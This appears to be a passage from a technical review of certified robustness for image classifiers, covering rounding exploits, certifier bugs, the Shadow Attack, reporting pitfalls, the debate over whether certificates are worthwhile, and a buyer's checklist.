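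Smoothing proofs also assume exact real numbers, while computers round. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2022) exploit this with a one-pixel classifier that subtracts 210/255 from its input, adds it back, and returns class 1 if the result exactly equals the input. Without rounding, the two would always be equal, but with rounding they are equal for practically every noisy copy of 210/255 and for only 46% of the noisy copies of 0. With σ = 0.5, the usual procedure certified a radius of 1.26 around 210/255, even though the smoothed classifier assigns the other class to 0, which is only 0.82 away.

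The same trick works on whole images. Voráček and Hein constructed a two-class classifier with 100% certified accuracy at an l_2 radius of 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, even though every one of these images had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. The classifier recognizes noisy copies of images it has stored, so a company that knew a regulator's test set could add such a classifier to an ordinary network and pass the test. Voráček and Hein compare this to the diesel cars that detected emissions tests.

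Their repair rounds every noisy pixel to a whole brightness level and uses random integers to draw the rounded value directly. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 9.87 seconds instead of 9.82 when the program reused the same noise for all images. Reuse doesn't change the error rate of a single certificate, but it may make wrong certificates occur together. For the ordinary network in their main comparison, the repair changed certified accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points, so rounding probably had little effect on most honestly reported results.

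Rounding can also break certificates that don't use noise. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) attacked unmodified models by searching just inside the computed radius for inputs that change the answer. The attack succeeded more than 50% of the time on random linear classifiers and up to 15% on an MNIST neural network. These rates come from measuring the size of the change with common software. With a guaranteed upper limit on the size, the attack succeeded less often, but still sometimes. Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius doesn't always fix the problem, because the rounding error depends on the model and the data. Jin and colleagues could still attack some radii after subtracting 0.1. They recommend interval arithmetic, which computes a lower and an upper limit for every result and rounds both outward.

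Programming errors can do more damage than rounding. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined a published certifier that relies on a limit to how fast a network's output can change. They repeatedly halved the weights in one layer of an MNIST network and doubled those in the next, which leaves the true limit almost unchanged. Because of a bug, the certifier then computed a limit that was far too small and reported 98.42% certified accuracy at an l_2 radius of 1.58. They found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images. They wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs about code, and used exact fractions instead of rounded numbers. They acknowledge that some rounding issues remain.

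Anyone who can run a certifier can test it for consistency. If two inputs get different answers, the distance between them must be at least the sum of their certified radii, because no input can lie in both certified regions. The one-pixel classifier fails this test. It is also worth running attacks inside the certified radius, since one success shows that the certificate is false. Testing partition voting instead requires training twice on the same data and comparing the networks.

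### Certified answers for altered images

A deployed system has to certify images that someone may already have altered. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, working at Maryland, designed an attack for this situation. Their Shadow Attack makes smooth changes to an image's brightness and keeps its color balance nearly constant. The image still looks natural, even though the l_2 change is large. The attack optimizes the change over 400 noisy copies, so that nearly all of them vote for the same wrong class. The smoothed classifier then returns that class with a large certificate. The average certified radii were:

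| Data set | σ | Natural images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, a system that rejected images with small radii would probably have rejected more natural images than attacked ones. The paper describes the larger radii of attacked images as a general result, but on ImageNet they appeared only at the lowest noise level, where the difference was tiny. Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten target classes on ImageNet, so trying more might have produced larger radii.

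The attack shows that a certificate is not reliable evidence that a label is right or that nobody has altered the image. The theorem still holds, and Ghiasi and colleagues say that the certificates remain technically correct. If the original image was classified correctly, a wrong answer with a radius of 0.65 proves that the attacker changed the image by more than 0.65.

A narrower guarantee still holds, as it does for strip voting. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, prove that if an attacker can change an image by at most ε, and the image the system receives is certified at ε, then the system would have given the original image the same answer. The system can't check that the change was within ε, because it never sees the original.

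Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that a certificate gives no information about whether an input has been attacked. Their example is a classifier that returns the same class for every input with a vote share of 75%, which certifies every input but is useless. Their argument is compatible with the theorem of Mangal and colleagues, which assumes a limit on the attacker and guarantees only that the answer does not change.

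Showing certified radii to users can also help an attacker, who learns not to search within that distance. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) describes an attack that uses this information. The attack produced the smallest adversarial change 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median size of the changes by more than 10%. Cullen and colleagues recommend giving certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

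### Fair comparisons

Clean and certified accuracy should come from the same classifier. Many papers report the accuracy at each radius using the noise level that works best there, and no single classifier achieves all of those results. In Voráček and Hein's tests, the best accuracy at radius 0 was 87.8%, with σ = 0.12, and the best at radius 1 was 33.8%, with σ = 0.5. But the first classifier certified nothing at radius 0.5 or above, and the second had an accuracy of only 70.8% at radius 0.

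An average radius can also hide a loss of accuracy. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, raised σ from 0.12 to 3.00 on CIFAR-10. Among correctly classified images, the average certified radius rose from 0.34 to 1.80. When they counted misclassified images as zero, the average peaked at 0.51 and then fell to 0.32, because by then the classifier was right on fewer than one image in five.

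Accuracy also falls much more for some classes than for others. With σ = 0.12, the classifier recognized 67% of cats and 92% of automobiles. With σ = 1.00, it recognized 22% of cats and 68% of ships. Mohapatra and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the region that the base classifier assigns to each class. If other classes surround a small region, strong noise pushes most copies of an image out of it, and the surrounding classes win the vote. Training with noise did not prevent this. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) calls the imbalance a serious fairness issue that must be solved before smoothing is fully usable in practice.

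Tuning on test data is more tempting and more harmful when the test set is small. Because smoothing is slow, researchers typically evaluate it on 1% of the ImageNet validation set, or 500 images. At a certified accuracy of 50%, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points either way. A developer who tries 20 equally good settings on these images and reports the best can overstate certified accuracy by up to about 4 points. Levine and Feizi avoided this in their patch paper by choosing the strip width on separate validation images.

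If a system answers only when it has a certificate, a buyer also needs to know how often it refuses and how often its certified answers are wrong. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, smoothing certified 70.1% of ImageNet images at an l_2 radius of 0.14, but only 56.1% were both certified and correct. Such a system would refuse 30% of clean images, and one in five of its answers would be wrong. An attacker could also force refusals.

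Those certificates took 2,000 runs of the classifier per image. The paper's faster method needs one run for the certificate, or 51 including the classification, but it guarantees only that, on average, at most 5% of future inputs will be approved even though an attack has changed the answer. If the system approves 56% of inputs, up to 9% of its approvals could be false. A certificate that holds for each input separately is a much stronger guarantee, so the two methods' certified accuracies are not directly comparable.

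Running times depend heavily on the hardware. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports 123.5 seconds per ImageNet image for ordinary smoothing with 100,000 noisy copies on a data-center GPU. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small single-board computer, a compact network took 11.5 minutes per CIFAR-10 image. Cullen and colleagues want papers to report memory use and how much of the computation can run in parallel, as well as time. Noisy copies can run on many GPUs at once, while methods that compute bounds layer by layer may need only one pass but a lot of memory.

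### The dispute over the value of certificates

Cullen and colleagues warn that certificates may amount to security theater. A company that believes its model is guaranteed safe may neglect other protections, while an attacker rotates the image or makes another change outside the threat model. A radius is also hard to interpret by itself, because an l_2 ball of radius 2 might contain many other natural images in one data set and none in another. Most of the software is research code, far from ready for deployment.

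Mangal and colleagues concede that few organizations use certified defenses and that companies deploy vulnerable models anyway, but they still consider l_p robustness a minimum requirement for security-critical uses. Nobody has a mathematical definition of "looks the same to a person", and an attacker could also fool a second neural network used to judge similarity. Methods developed for l_p balls can also work against other attacks, as when the Maryland group applied an l_1 certificate to flows of brightness. Unlike tests with known attacks, certificates also cover future attacks.

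Mangal and colleagues also dispute that robustness must reduce accuracy. If images of different classes are always at least 2ε apart, some classifier is accurate, robust at ε and easy to certify. That result doesn't show how to train one, and they acknowledge that such a classifier may need a much larger network. They favor the same type of fast certifier as the one in which Tobler and colleagues found the bugs. Klas Leino, their paper's second author, led the development of that certifier.

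The minimum-requirement argument supports funding research more than buying a product, because a system can meet a minimum requirement and still be insecure. A buyer benefits from a certificate when something outside the model limits the attacker to roughly the certified changes, and when the certificate affects a later decision, such as whether a person reviews the image.

It would also help to know how much certificates understate the robustness that attacks measure. In November 2020, NIST funded a two-year, $387,000 project by Feizi on this gap between certified and empirical defenses. According to Herd's announcement, *Feizi Funded by NIST to Develop Standard Evaluations of ML Robustness* (2020), Feizi planned to develop metrics for how effective a defense is, whether it scales to deep networks, and whether it transfers between models. He also intended to produce models with provably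 robust predictions and robust explanations of them, along with evaluation standards for deep learning. The announcement predates any results.

Li and colleagues have since benchmarked more than 20 certification and training methods with open software, but in 2025 Cullen and colleagues still called for a shared framework for comparing certificates. The Maryland group's own MNIST results suggest that no single conversion factor would work for all certificates. The median successful attack was about four times as large as the median certificate when attacks changed pixels, and about 100 times as large when they moved brightness between pixels.

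### Checklist

1. Does the certificate come from actual runs of the deployed classifier, with a stated error rate that accounts for the number of certificates?
2. Does the program control rounding errors, and has anyone attacked it inside its certified radius?
3. Does the guarantee hold for each input, or only on average?
4. Does it apply to the image the system receives, and what keeps the attacker within the assumed limit?
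5. Do clean and certified accuracy come from the same classifier, and what are the results for each class?
6. How many test inputs were there, and did the developer choose the settings on different data?
7. How often does the system refuse to answer, and how often are its certified answers wrong?
8. How long does one certified answer take on the hardware that will run it?
9. Which likely attacks fall outside the threat model, and what protects against them?
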